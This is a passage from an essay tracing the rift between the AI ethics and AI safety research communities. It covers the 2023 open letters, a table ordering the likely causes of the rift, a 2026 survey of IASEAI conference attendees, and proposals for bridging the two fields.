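The Future of Life Institute published its call for a pause in March 2023, and it gained more than 30,000 signatures. Ethics researchers objected that it focused too much on speculative risks and ignored harms that AI companies were already causing. In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 people had signed it, including top executives of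 three leading AI companies. People who already thought that talk of extinction served the industry were likely to notice those executives' names.

Häggström reports a surge of complaints after the two letters. He found that demands for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, although he had expected them from both sides. He sympathises with the safety side, though, and the result depends on whether one counts only demands for silence or also belittling remarks. Ethics researchers complain of such remarks, including safety advocates calling their concerns "pet issues" or treating them as arguments about status.

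The letters don't seem to have drawn attention away from AI ethics. According to Häggström, Erich Grunewald tracked several indicators of attention and resources for the field through the rest of 2023 and found a substantial net increase. But so much else happened in AI that year that the increase can't be attributed to the letters.

### The causes in order

Most of the joint events took place between 2015 and 2017, which allows a rough ordering.

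| Cause | When | Could it have caused the split without joint events? |
|---|---|---|
| Disciplines and standards of evidence | Long before 2014 | Yes, as separation; less plausibly as hostility |
| Separate funders and effective altruism | From the early 2000s, with a surge in 2022 | Yes |
| Unequal standing by race and gender | Before 2014; a public complaint by 2016 | Partly, since people had to notice who was getting attention |
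| Company interests | Before 2014, and stronger as AI became profitable | Partly, since companies gave both communities reasons to complain |
| Gebru's departure from Google | December 2020 | No, but it could have deepened an existing split |
| The open letters | March and May 2023 | No, but they made the split far more public |

A similar division in nanotechnology suggests that the split between AI ethics and AI safety needed no special trigger. Baum cites research on that field, where a mainstream majority wanted attention and funding for existing work and a minority cared about distant, transformative possibilities. AI conferences could not have caused that division. Such divisions probably arise when a technology's prospects are uncertain and funding is limited.

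Separate training and funding could therefore have kept AI ethics and AI safety apart even if nobody had gone to San Juan. They explain the hostility less well, because researchers in separate fields usually ignore each other. To become hostile, people also had to believe that the other side was taking something from them or helping those who did. Crawford believed this by 2016, and she may have got the idea from joint events or from newspapers. The events of 2020 and 2023 came too late to explain her complaint, but they probably explain much of the bitterness that outsiders noticed afterwards.

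### Relations in 2026

By 2026 the two communities had a conference meant for both, run by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). It brings together researchers from universities, companies, nonprofits and government and, unlike FAccT and AIES, attracts many technical safety researchers. Bo and colleagues recruited most of their respondents through the 2026 meeting.

Those respondents disagreed less than one would expect from the history. Bo and her colleagues asked them to rate four risks, and they rated human extinction and biased decisions the most serious. Technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers gave the risks similar ratings. Each group had only 25 to 32 people, so the survey could have missed moderate differences. Still, a sociotechnical researcher who dismissed the risk of extinction would have been unusual in this sample. Of the 93 respondents,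 77 identified with more than one research area.

Participants collaborated less than their agreement would suggest. Technical researchers reported the least collaboration across disciplines, significantly less than sociotechnical or governance researchers. Roytburg and Miller had found a similar separation in co-authorship. But technical researchers include people outside AI safety, such as those who write software to detect bias. People who attend a conference on safe and ethical AI are also likely to be friendlier to the other side than colleagues who don't attend.

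Bristow and colleagues suggest remedies for the split in a short version of their paper for the 2024 AIES conference. They propose that institutions employ separate teams for different concerns, and that researchers test disputed claims where they can. They also ask people to say publicly when they agree with the other side, since everyone may otherwise assume they are alone. Scott Alexander had described that problem at Asilomar, among researchers who hid their interest in safety.

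Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider the simpler step of counting any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. Work on discrimination would then qualify automatically. They acknowledge that this conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations usually describe their field. Some ethics researchers might also see it as a takeover, because the safety side has more money.

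That imbalance was noticeable at IASEAI. One governance researcher told Bo and colleagues that "the safety groups have money and presence" there. A sociotechnical researcher thought the attempts to connect the fields "didn't quite work this year", and wanted people to approach their differences in a structured way before deciding whether they loved or hated each other's work. The same researcher thought social scientists should seek out safety researchers instead of waiting for an invitation.
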